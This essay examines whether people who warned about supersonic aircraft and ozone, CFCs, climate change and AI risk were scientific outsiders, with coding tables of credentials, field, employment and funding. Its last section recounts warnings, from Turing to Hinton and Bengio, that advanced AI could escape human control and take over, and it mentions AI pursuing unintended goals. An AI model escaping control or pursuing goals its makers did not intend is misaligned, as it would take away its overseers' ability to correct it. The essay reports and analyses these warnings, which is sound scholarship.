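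Harold Johnston was a chemist who studied the reaction between ozone and nitrogen dioxide for his doctorate in the 1940s, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Harold S. Johnston*. He already knew the reactions that mattered, but he had not worked on the stratosphere. He dates his entry into "the field of stratospheric photochemistry" to the mistake he found in March 1971. That month he asked a government research panel to recommend treating nitrogen oxides as potentially important to stratospheric chemistry, and the panel voted against him. He was partly an outsider by field, and an insider by credentials, employment and funding. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) now calls him one of the century's most exceptional atmospheric chemists, but that reputation rests largely on the warning, which he published in *Science* later in 1971.

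Whether Johnston was right is harder to settle. Kurlander reports that he also gave an extreme version of the warning, saying that 500 aircraft could thin the ozone so much that daylight would blind animals living outdoors. A National Academy of Sciences panel judged his conclusions credible in 1972, according to the headline of Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972). But the forecasts kept changing as chemists remeasured the reactions. For a standard injection of nitrogen oxides, one laboratory's model gave a 33 per cent loss of ozone in 1972 and a 10 per cent loss in 1975. From 1977 to 1980 the same model gave a small gain, and in 1981 a loss of about 5 per cent. Johnston wrote in 1981 that nobody could yet prove large fleets safe or unsafe. Congress had cancelled the American aircraft in 1971, so nobody tested the forecasts with a large fleet.

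Paul Crutzen, a Dutch scientist, had a doctorate in meteorology from Stockholm and a research fellowship at Oxford when he proposed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides control the natural amount of ozone. Johnston describes this as a contribution to pure science, which makes Crutzen a discoverer. He became a warner soon afterwards, with a 1971 paper on the effect of aircraft and his concern that fertilizers might release more nitrous oxide, a gas that turns into nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. He was an insider by credentials, field, employment and funding. But he had begun his career as a civil engineer and come to meteorology as a computer programmer. He also had little formal training in chemistry, so if that is the responsible field, he was the outsider and Johnston the insider.

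### James Lovelock and the air over the Atlantic

James Lovelock, an English inventor and scientist, left salaried research in the early 1960s to live on consulting fees and inventions, with a laboratory at home. He had a chemistry degree, a doctorate in medicine, and an honorary position at the University of Reading. He was an outsider by employment and mostly an outsider by funding too.

Lovelock had invented a detector that could find tiny traces of some gases. He used it to show that a common CFC was always present in the air near his home in western Ireland, and then on a ship from England to Antarctica. As Bonolis recounts, the amount in the air was roughly comparable to all that industry had ever made, which suggested that almost none was breaking down. A research council had turned down his grant request, and he paid for much of the work himself.

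James Lovelock thought CFCs would be useful for tracking the movement of air. In a 1973 paper in *Nature*, he and two colleagues wrote that the gases presented "no conceivable hazard". He later called the remark one of his greatest blunders. After Rowland and Molina published their warning, he doubted the danger was urgent and urged people not to rush into a ban.

Lovelock comes closest in the ozone story to the admired lone outsider. His independence let him pursue a measurement that a committee had declined to fund, but it did not help him see the danger. Despite his discovery, he never gave a warning, so a count of warnings would leave him out. To find out whether independent scientists notice dangers sooner, a researcher would also have to count the dangers they missed.

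### Rowland and Molina

Rowland earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago under the future Nobel laureate Willard Libby, then taught at Princeton and Kansas. In 1964 he moved to the new University of California campus at Irvine as the first chairman of its chemistry department. The Atomic Energy Commission had funded his research since 1956. Most of that work was on how very energetic radioactive atoms behave, a subject with little connection to meteorology.

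Sherwood Rowland came to the subject largely by chance. On a train to Vienna after a conference in 1970, he met the Atomic Energy Commission official who organized its workshops for chemists and meteorologists. At one of these workshops, in January 1972, he heard about Lovelock's measurements of the gas CFC-11 in the atmosphere and wondered what would eventually happen to it. He added the question to his yearly grant proposal in 1973, and the commission, which already funded his research, paid for the work.

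Molina joined Rowland that autumn as a postdoctoral researcher, after a doctorate at Berkeley on chemical lasers. Rowland offered him a choice of projects, and Molina took the one furthest from both men's experience. In *Mario J. Molina*, his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he calls atmospheric chemistry a field "about which I knew very little". In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he describes it as "a new field for us". This is strong evidence that both were outsiders by field, although Molina was speaking long afterwards and people often enjoy stressing how little they knew at the start.

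Rowland and Molina succeeded partly because they had already studied compounds similar to CFCs in the laboratory. Molina says they knew the compounds' chemical properties but not their atmospheric chemistry. Within three months they had worked out the chlorine cycle. They then consulted Johnston at Berkeley, who told them that Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had reached similar conclusions about chlorine months earlier. Cicerone and Stolarski had been studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, but volcanoes turned out to supply very little chlorine to the stratosphere. The source Rowland and Molina had found was CFCs, which were being released at a rate of about a million tons a year.

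Molina and Rowland published in *Nature* in June 1974, held a press conference in September and later testified to legislators. They were discoverers, warners and publicists at once, which makes them easier to classify than Rachel Carson. Bonolis reports in *Mario J. Molina* that the first test of their calculations came in 1975, when two research groups sent up balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amounts of CFC at each height matched the calculations very closely. The measurements showed that the gases reached the stratosphere and broke up there, but not how much ozone they destroyed.

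### The companies that made CFCs

DuPont, the largest maker of the gases, responded to the warning by calling the theory unproven. It told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, and repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975. The industry also paid for an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British expert on the atmosphere, who argued that human activity was too small to affect it much. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Within three weeks, after an international scientific panel reported that ozone had declined, the company announced that it would stop making the gases.

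Like the company chemist in the fuel-additive example, DuPont's scientists were outsiders by employment only in comparison with university scientists. They had the best access to production figures. In 1972 DuPont invited other makers to a seminar on what happened to CFCs in the environment, and the industry began to fund research, but no company warned the public. Boeing's laboratory, by contrast, published its own estimate of ozone loss while Boeing was still building the aircraft. In both cases, working for the company gave scientists information, but that did not reliably lead to a warning. The companies' stake in CFCs is an obvious explanation for their silence, although in 1974 even a disinterested chemist could fairly have said that nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

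Scorer was an insider by field, unlike Rowland and Molina, so people who preferred to trust specialists could reasonably have believed him, but he was wrong about the ozone layer.

### The hole over Antarctica

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, a government-funded institute whose staff had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. In May 1985 they reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels over the station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, and they suggested chlorine as the cause. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

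Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin were insiders by most tests, although people like to describe them as three obscure men who beat a rich space agency with an old instrument. Measuring ozone was their job, and the usual public funder paid for it. Farman and Shanklin had no doctorates, however, so they were at least partly outsiders by credentials. Rowland and Molina, by contrast, had doctorates but came from another field.

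The 1974 theory forecast a gradual loss of ozone, mostly high in the stratosphere. It did not predict the hole over Antarctica, where the sudden loss depended on reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Molina later reproduced these reactions in the laboratory. The two chemists were right that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, but not about where the damage would first be obvious or how fast it would come.

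### The codings compared

The table uses the comparisons above. It also includes Lovelock and DuPont, who took part in the dispute but gave no warning.

| Person or group | Credentials | Field | Employment | Funding | Political stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 1970 | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| McDonald, 1971 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown | Partly outside |
| Johnston, 1971 | Inside | Partly outside | Inside | Inside | Unknown |
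| Crutzen, 1971 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown |
| Lovelock, 1973 (no warning) | Inside | Partly outside | Outside | Outside | Unknown |
| Rowland and Molina, 1974 | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Unknown |
| DuPont's scientists, 1974 (no warning) | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Unknown |
| Farman and colleagues, 1985 | Partly outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown |

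If outsiders are defined by field, two outsiders gave the decisive warning about CFCs. If they are defined by employment, no outsider gave a warning, because everyone who warned held a university or government post, while Lovelock and the companies' scientists, who held neither, discounted the danger. Any hit rate calculated from the table's eight rows therefore depends on which column is used to define an outsider.

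The evidence is weakest on political stance. Rowland's family often talked about the environment around 1970, and Molina had been dismayed as a student to learn that others were developing powerful lasers as weapons. These facts don't show how either man's politics compared with those of the people who would decide about CFCs.

Primack and von Hippel use another definition in their history of the supersonic aircraft. They call some of the scientists who opposed it insiders because those scientists had served the executive branch. One was the physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a confidential review of the project for the White House. Their best example of an outsider is William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned against sonic booms in his spare time and used only public information. Shurcliff had worked for the government's wartime research office and for Harvard, so he would be an insider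 by credentials and employment in the table above.

### Was Rowland an outsider at all?

There is a good case that Rowland was not an outsider. He was a full professor who had founded a department, held government grants for 18 years and published in *Nature*, and he could visit Johnston for advice. He and Molina were also answering a chemical question, which was how CFC molecules break up and what the chlorine does next. If chemistry is the responsible field, he was an insider by every measure for which there is evidence.

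Whether these scientists were outsiders therefore depends on the choice of field. In 1974 chemists in general were not the authorities on the ozone layer, and most knew no more about the stratosphere than Molina did. But some chemists, such as Johnston, had already joined the debate, so the boundary of the field had begun to move. Rowland was an outsider by field in 1974, but only from a neighboring discipline. He would have been further outside in 1970, before the dispute over supersonic aircraft drew chemists in.

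The way other scientists treated Rowland after his warning can make him look more of an outsider than he was. For roughly ten years chemistry departments seldom invited him to lecture, although he remained a professor at Irvine throughout. Because this happened after the warning, and probably because of it, it doesn't show that he was an outsider when he gave it. The cold reception also came from his own discipline, where he was most clearly an insider. His case shows that even well-placed scientists can be treated coldly when they dissent.

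Rowland's case gives the public little reason to listen to amateurs. It gives more reason to listen to qualified scientists who have moved into a neighbouring field, especially when the open question depends on skills they have and that field's specialists lack.

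## Were the people who warned about climate change outsiders?

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation, or heat, that the ground gives off, so adding it to the air by burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet. This idea took more than a century to become a warning that specialists accepted, and the people who put it forward changed a great deal in that time, from an amateur who measured the effect at home with glass cylinders in 1856 to the head of a NASA institute who described it to the US Senate in 1988.

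The outsider in popular accounts is usually Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who linked rising temperatures to burning fuel in 1938. Civil Beat's *How an Amateur Meteorologist Set Off a Climate Change Debate in 1938* (2022) gives the usual story, that the scientific establishment saw him as an outsider but he was right. To check whether he was an outsider, the codings below treat meteorology, including the study of climate, as the responsible field from 1900 onwards. The other standards are the same as for ozone.

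### Foote and Arrhenius

Eunice Foote studied for two years at the Troy Female Seminary in New York, where she trained in a chemistry laboratory. Distillations' *How Two Outsider Scientists Saw Inside Climate Change* (2021) describes how she filled pairs of glass cylinders with air, water vapour, hydrogen, oxygen or carbon dioxide, put one of each pair in the sun and the other in the shade, and measured their temperatures. Carbon dioxide absorbed the most heat. She inferred that the Earth would have been warmer if its air had ever held more of the gas.

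In 1856 Joseph Henry of the Smithsonian Institution read Eunice Foote's paper to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. ASME's *The Engineer Who Discovered Global Warming* says the meeting did not let her present it because she was a woman, while Distillations gives her amateur status as the likely reason. Few people noticed the work until a retired petroleum geologist came across it and announced the find in 2011. Foote was an outsider by credentials and employment, but no discipline yet had authority over the question, so the entry for field is "not applicable". She also gave no warning, since she was speculating about the Earth's past.

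Svante Arrhenius was an established scientist, a professor in Stockholm who later won a Nobel Prize for chemistry. He presented the work published as *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid* to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. He wanted to explain the ice ages, and in 1896 he calculated that halving the carbon dioxide in the air would cool Europe by 4 to 5°C and that doubling it would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. His colleague Arvid Högbom had found that industry already emitted the gas about as fast as natural geological processes did.

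Arrhenius did not think warming was a problem. According to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history by the American Institute of Physics, he expected carbon dioxide to take about 3,000 years to double at the rate people were then burning fossil fuels, and a few degrees of warming did not sound bad in Sweden. Others were keener, such as the chemist Walther Nernst, who fantasised about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate.

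Most scientists soon gave up the theory because of a laboratory measurement. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported that when his assistant removed a third of the carbon dioxide from a tube, hardly any more infrared radiation passed through it. Ångström concluded that the gas already absorbed nearly all it could, so adding more would make little difference. Water vapour, which is far more abundant, seemed to absorb the same wavelengths.

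This argument treats the atmosphere as a single slab, but heat escapes to space from the thin upper air, which is very dry. Adding carbon dioxide there raises the height from which heat escapes. The higher air is colder and radiates less, so the planet warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives. Arrhenius made part of this reply, but few scientists noticed or understood it, and the specialists were wrong about carbon dioxide's effect on climate for about half a century. In 1929 the British meteorologist George Simpson wrote that it was "now generally accepted" that changes in carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect, as Fleming recounts in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*.

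### What Callendar calculated

Callendar learned physics in the laboratory of his father Hugh, a professor at Imperial College London. He earned a certificate in mechanics and mathematics in 1922 and became a leading British authority on the properties of steam. The British Electrical and Allied Industries Research Association, which represented turbine makers, supported his paid work. He studied the climate unpaid, at home in his spare time.

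His 1938 paper, *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, combined several calculations:

1. He estimated that people had added about 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years by burning fuel, and that about three quarters of it had stayed there.
2. He compared old measurements of the air with recent ones and found that the concentration had risen from about 290 parts per million around 1900, by up to 10 per cent.
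3. He calculated how much more infrared radiation the air would send down to the ground as a result. This would warm the ground by 0.003°C a year. A doubling of the gas would warm it by 2°C.
4. He averaged temperature records from weather stations around the world and found that the land had warmed by about 0.005°C a year.

By these figures, carbon dioxide explained about 60 per cent of the warming. Callendar also compared city weather stations with rural ones to check whether growing cities had caused the trend, and found no sign that they had.

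His temperature record has held up well. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compared it with a modern record that uses many more stations and found a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a longer series he published in 1961, the correlation was 0.92.

The rest of Callendar's paper was weaker. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, note that he kept the air temperature fixed while he warmed the ground, and that he ignored the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which Arrhenius had included. He also assumed that people would keep burning fuel at a constant rate. Most importantly, he was right that burning fuel warms the planet, but probably wrong that it explained most of the warming up to 1938. Scientists now think that natural causes produced much of that warming, and that the human influence did not stand out until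 the 1970s. Hawkins and Jones call him perhaps "slightly fortunate" that the rise was larger than carbon dioxide alone would have caused.

### How the meteorologists received him

Callendar presented his paper to the Royal Meteorological Society in February 1938. Simpson called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". According to *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate* (Perkowitz, 2021), Simpson also said a non-expert could not properly appreciate how the circulation of the air affects its absorption of radiation. Rodney Brooks made the same kind of objection to Elon Musk eighty years later.

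Other objections had nothing to do with Callendar's standing. The old measurements of carbon dioxide were unreliable, since a change of wind could bring factory smoke. He had left out convection, the rising of warm air, which carries much of the heat away from the ground. A warmer atmosphere might also form more clouds, which would reflect sunlight. According to AIP's history, the scientists who brushed him aside "were reasoning well enough".

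It is hard to tell how much Callendar's outsider status hurt him, but a government scientist who made a similar argument got less attention. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 4°C. Hardly anyone noticed his paper, which appeared in a physics journal that few meteorologists read. Callendar's paper appeared in the meteorologists' own journal, and climatology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned his work. According to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*, in 1960 Callendar listed the reasons why leading scientists disliked his theory, ending with "They did not think of it themselves!"

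Callendar was an outsider by credentials, field and funding. He was also an outsider by employment relative to weather services and meteorology departments, although he did his steam research in a laboratory at Imperial College. Fleming (2007) notes in *The Callendar Effect* that Callendar held no academic appointments. No one who warned about the ozone layer was an outsider on as many dimensions. But Callendar grew up among distinguished physicists, and Fleming's encyclopedia entry *Callendar, Guy Stewart* records that he was a Fellow of the Royal Meteorological Society and sat on its council. The council seat affects his coding for 1938 only if he already held it then.

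### Does a claim count as a warning if its author welcomes the effect?

Callendar ended his paper by saying that burning fossil fuel "is likely to prove beneficial to mankind in several ways". He said farmers could grow crops further north, plants would grow faster with more carbon dioxide, and the "deadly glaciers" would not return. He estimated that the planet held enough fuel to multiply the carbon dioxide in the air tenfold, so he did not think supply would limit the change. Ed Hawkins, replying to a reader on Climate Lab Book, agreed that there were some benefits but noted that Callendar had missed rising seas and extreme heatwaves.

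Callendar predicted no serious harm, so he gave no warning. There is still a reasonable case for counting him among the people who did, because meteorologists disputed the warming effect, and once they accepted it, other people could work out the harm. Anyone in 1938 who wanted to know whether coal would change the climate would have learned more from Callendar than from Simpson.

If Callendar counts as someone who warned about climate change, so must everyone else who correctly predicted a large effect of a technology and thought it harmless or welcome. James Lovelock would count for finding CFCs in the air. Anyone coding the cases would also have to find all the predicted effects that turned out to be harmless, which nobody now remembers as warnings. Counting Callendar only because the warming proved dangerous would mean choosing cases by their outcome. He is better recorded as a discoverer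 who correctly predicted the warming but wrongly thought it would be good.

A review quoted on the American Meteorological Society's page for *The Callendar Effect* argues that credit for the carbon dioxide theory belongs to Joseph Fourier, John Tyndall and Arrhenius, not Callendar. Those three were established scientists, so on that view outsiders were less important to the discovery. Callendar still has a strong claim to have produced the first evidence that the warming had begun.

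### Revelle, Keeling and the official reports

In the 1950s specialists began to take the theory seriously again. The physicist Gilbert Plass used new measurements and digital computers to answer Simpson's objections. In 1957 Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess studied how quickly the oceans absorb carbon dioxide. They cited Callendar, called the rise in the gas the "Callendar effect", and estimated that its concentration would increase by 20 to 40 per cent by the end of the century. Archer and Pierrehumbert think that Callendar had understood the oceans' slow uptake of the gas better than Revelle and Suess did twenty years later.

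Charles Keeling, a chemist, had built a more sensitive instrument for measuring carbon dioxide. According to ASME's account, he had studied Callendar's papers and realised he could fill the gaps in the data. The US Weather Bureau provided money, Scripps hired him, and in March 1958 his instrument on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa recorded 313 parts per million. Within a few years his readings showed a steady rise. Callendar could not have made such a series alone in his spare time, because it required years of measurements by the same careful method and an observatory far from any factory.

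Revelle and Keeling were insiders by credentials, employment and funding, but like Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, they came from neighbouring fields. Revelle was an oceanographer and Keeling was a chemist.

In 1965 a panel of President Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. Revelle chaired the group that wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide, and Keeling was a member. The group warned that by 2000 the gas might cause marked changes in climate that could harm people. Revelle had already served as science adviser to the interior secretary, Stewart Udall, so he was an insider in politics too.

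In 1979 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, asked a panel under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to check the theory. The panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and warned that waiting for proof might mean waiting too long. JASON, a group of mostly physicists who advised the government, had reached a similar figure that year. Its member Gordon MacDonald had sat beside Russell Train at the 1970 hearing on supersonic aircraft.

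### James Hansen

James Hansen was an insider by credentials, field, employment and funding when he testified to a Senate committee in June 1988. He said he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation, and he attributed it to the greenhouse effect. He had trained as a physicist and astronomer and first studied the atmosphere of Venus, but by then he had modelled the Earth's climate for more than ten years and was director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies.

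Hansen was also a dissenter, at least on how certain the evidence was. Many climate scientists agreed that the planet would warm but thought it too early to say that the warming had begun. In 1989 the journal *Science* ran a news story about the dispute headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". A history that celebrates people who spoke up against their colleagues could include him, but he was not an outsider.

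### The scientists at Exxon

Exxon's scientists also knew a great deal about climate change. In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that the company's scientists had warned executives about "potentially catastrophic" warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the accuracy of the scientists' forecasts.

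Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal ExxonMobil documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for projections of future temperatures based on assumptions about greenhouse gases. They found 16 projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, seven of which were internal memos. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues then compared each projection with the temperatures observed from its date of publication up to 2019.

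They ran two tests. One compared projected and observed warming per decade. The other compared projected and observed warming for a given increase in heat-trapping gases, so that a good climate model would not fail because somebody had misjudged future emissions. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between it and the observations included zero. When they counted every projection separately, 10 of the 16 passed the first test and 12 passed the second. When they counted each graph or table once, 10 of the 12 passed the first test and 9 passed the second. The reported range of 63 to 83 per cent runs from the lowest of these shares to the highest.

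A vague projection passes such a test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one no better than the forecast of no change scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent on both tests, and those that the company's own scientists modelled averaged 72 and 75 per cent. Hansen's three projections from 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent on the first test. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, forecast too much warming and did worse than a forecast of no change on the second test.

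Supran and Oreskes, two of the three researchers, are not neutral. They have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for institutions to sell their shares in those companies. But the calculation uses published graphs and temperature records, so others can repeat it. The projections also agree with those that academic and government scientists made at the time.

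Exxon's scientists were outsiders by employment in comparison with universities, and insiders in comparison with the industry. Their memos also count as a warning, although the company kept them private. The company's public statements said something quite different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. Someone who wanted to know whether industry insiders were right about the climate would get opposite answers from the laboratory and the chief executive's office. (Whether the source of money generally affects research results is a separate question.)

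### The physicists who disagreed

By the 1990s the warning was the mainstream view in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess the research, concluded in its second report in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Several of the most prominent critics of this view were now outsiders, since they came from other fields.

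In 1984 Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had studied the structure of solids, founded the George C. Marshall Institute with Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, at first to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. In June 1996 he accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of changing a chapter of its report after scientists had approved it. The scientists responsible replied that they had made the changes to answer reviewers' comments, as the rules required.

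In the article, Seitz told readers that he had spent more than sixty years in American science and had been president of both the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society. This was true, but none of it concerned the climate. In 1998 he used the same credentials in a letter accompanying a petition against limits on greenhouse gases, and the Academy had to state publicly that it had no connection with the petition.

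Fred Singer described himself as an atmospheric physicist, which would make him an insider, and he had a better case for this than Seitz. His doctorate was in physics, but he had studied the upper atmosphere with rockets, directed the US weather satellite service in the early 1960s and taught environmental sciences at the University of Virginia for over twenty years. A strict coder should call him at most partly an outsider by field. Some evidence also supported him in 1995, when satellite measurements showed little warming of the lower atmosphere. Other researchers later found errors in those measurements, partly caused by drift in the satellites' orbits, and the corrected measurements showed warming.

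Some critics also had close ties to the field. Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that Hansen later led. Richard Lindzen, a professor of meteorology at MIT, was an insider who doubted that warming would be large. Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that politics united Seitz, Singer and their allies, who had supported strong defence in the Cold War and distrusted government regulation. The founding purpose of the Marshall Institute fits this explanation, but a scientist's politics do not prove that a particular argument about satellites is wrong.

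### The codings compared

No government was deciding what to do about carbon dioxide before the 1960s, so a coder cannot compare the politics of Foote, Arrhenius or Callendar with those of policymakers. For Seitz and Singer the answer is mixed, because the Clinton administration favoured limits on emissions while most of the Republican majority in Congress opposed them. Each entry describes the person at the date given.

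| Person or group | Credentials | Field | Employment | Funding | Political stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foote, 1856 (no warning) | Outside | Not applicable | Outside | Unknown | Unknown |
| Arrhenius, 1896 (no warning) | Inside | Not applicable | Inside | Unknown | Unknown |
| Callendar, 1938 (no warning) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Unknown |
| Revelle, 1965 | Inside | Partly outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
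| Keeling, 1965 | Inside | Partly outside | Inside | Inside | Unknown |
| Exxon's scientists, 1977 | Inside | Partly outside | Outside | Outside | Unknown |
| Charney's panel, 1979 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown |
| Hansen, 1988 | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Unknown |
| Singer, 1995 (rejected the warning) | Inside | Partly outside | Partly outside | Outside | Partly outside |
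| Seitz, 1996 (rejected the warning) | Inside | Outside | Partly outside | Outside | Partly outside |

Everyone in the table who warned of harm was an insider by credentials, and the only outsiders by employment among them worked for an oil company. Callendar, the one clear outsider on four dimensions, expected the warming to be beneficial. Counting only people who gave warnings would therefore leave out Callendar, who was right about the effect, and the physicists Seitz and Singer, who were wrong about it and rejected a warning.

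In 1938 Callendar, a steam engineer and an outsider to meteorology, understood the effect of carbon dioxide better than the leading meteorologists did. By 1995 the meteorologists had changed their minds and the best-known outsider, Seitz, was wrong, so someone who had learned from Callendar's story to side with outsiders would have chosen the wrong side.

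## Are the people who warn about AI outsiders?

People have warned since the first computers that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Many critics of this warning take separate warnings about fraud, lost jobs and surveillance more seriously. Most climate scientists agreed about the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate by 1995, but AI researchers are still divided about the risk of losing control of AI and about who counts as an expert on it.

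The codings below use a doctorate in a scientific or technical subject as the standard for credentials. Research money usually comes from governments and, since about 2012, from the companies that build AI, which now fund most research on the most capable systems. Field and employment each have to be judged against two groups. A researcher at a leading developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI is an outsider to universities and government agencies but an insider to the firms that have the newest systems. A professor of machine learning, the branch of AI that trains systems on data, may know little about research on AI safety.

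### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the computer, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that we should then expect them to take control. In *Facing AI extinction*, the machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) cites this remark and asks why so many of today's AI researchers play down the danger. Turing helped to run the university's computing laboratory, so he was an insider by credentials and employment. Artificial intelligence did not yet have a name, textbooks or committees, so his entry for field is "not applicable".

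Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that a machine might work too fast for people to interrupt it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. He was partly an outsider by field, because the researchers who had founded AI four years earlier kept their distance from cybernetics. He was also partly an outsider politically, because he had publicly refused to work on weapons since 1947, while the armed forces paid for much of American computing research.

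I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described in 1965 a machine clever enough to design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". His paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, though he added that it would have to be docile enough for people to control. He is often listed as an early warner, but like Callendar he foresaw a large effect and welcomed it, so a strict coder should record no warning in 1965. In the 1990s he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

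All three were about as well placed to judge computers as anyone alive then. The AI warning therefore began with experts, although none of them gave the danger more than a small part of his time.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent nearly all of his career on the danger of AI. He never attended high school or university. In 2000 he co-founded a small institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was at first meant to speed up the development of superhuman AI. By 2001 he was arguing that its designers would have to make sure it was friendly to people. The Spectator (2025) calls him a "combative autodidact" and mentions his Harry Potter fan fiction. Private donors funded the institute. Among the people who gave warnings in the ozone, climate and AI cases, he is the only one who was an outsider by credentials, field, employment and funding at once.

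In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, they often admit to stepping outside their expertise and make huge, confident recommendations anyway. The reviewer's example is their proposal that nuclear powers threaten to attack any country that pursues the research. The complaint is fair, but the proposal concerns military strategy, and a professor of machine learning would be an outsider to that too.

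Nick Bostrom had a doctorate in philosophy and a university post when, in 2002, he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A profile of him, *the misfit prodigy*, describes how he made his case to the university's development office and won over a wealthy donor named Martin. Bostrom's university employment made him an insider, but his field and, from 2005, his funding made him an outsider. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to a wide audience.

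In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scientific society for AI researchers, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. People who trusted the specialists in that decade had good reason to ignore Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began to warn publicly in 2014. At the time he was an insider by credentials, field, employment and funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, gave about $5.5 million for a research centre under him. Someone classifying him after that date would find the philanthropic money and might assume it came before his warnings, when it resulted from them. Rodney Brooks complained in 2017 that the people raising the alarm did not work in AI, which was untrue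 of Russell.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for the research behind modern AI. *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection by AI Impacts, quotes him telling the journalist Martin Ford in 2018 that he was not concerned about the warnings and that such scenarios were "not realistic" given how people built AI at the time. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training very large systems. He told the *Financial Times* that disagreement among experts meant they did not know whether AI could be dangerous, and that not knowing was a reason to act.

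Bengio rejected the warning in 2018 and gave it himself in 2023, though his doctorate, discipline and university were the same. A count of insiders on each side would therefore have placed him differently in those two years. His 2018 answer may have been right about the systems of that time, since he limited it to them.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers of AI. His estimates of the risk vary with the question. In early 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that 10 per cent was a reasonable figure for the chance of human extinction within 20 years. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives his independent assessment as more than 50 per cent. Even with a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, he seems to give lower figures to allow for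 colleagues who disagree with him.

Hinton and Bengio moved towards a view that outsiders had held for twenty years. Meteorologists did much the same with the carbon dioxide theory, but they had new measurements, whereas Hinton and Bengio were mostly reacting to how fast AI was improving. That rapid improvement is evidence that powerful AI may come soon, but weaker evidence that people would lose control of it.

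### Which field is responsible?

In the 2000s, the responsible field was AI research, if any field was, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were outside it. Today there are two serious candidates, machine learning and AI safety. Machine-learning researchers build the systems and know best how they work. AI safety researchers study why a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how people could keep control of it.

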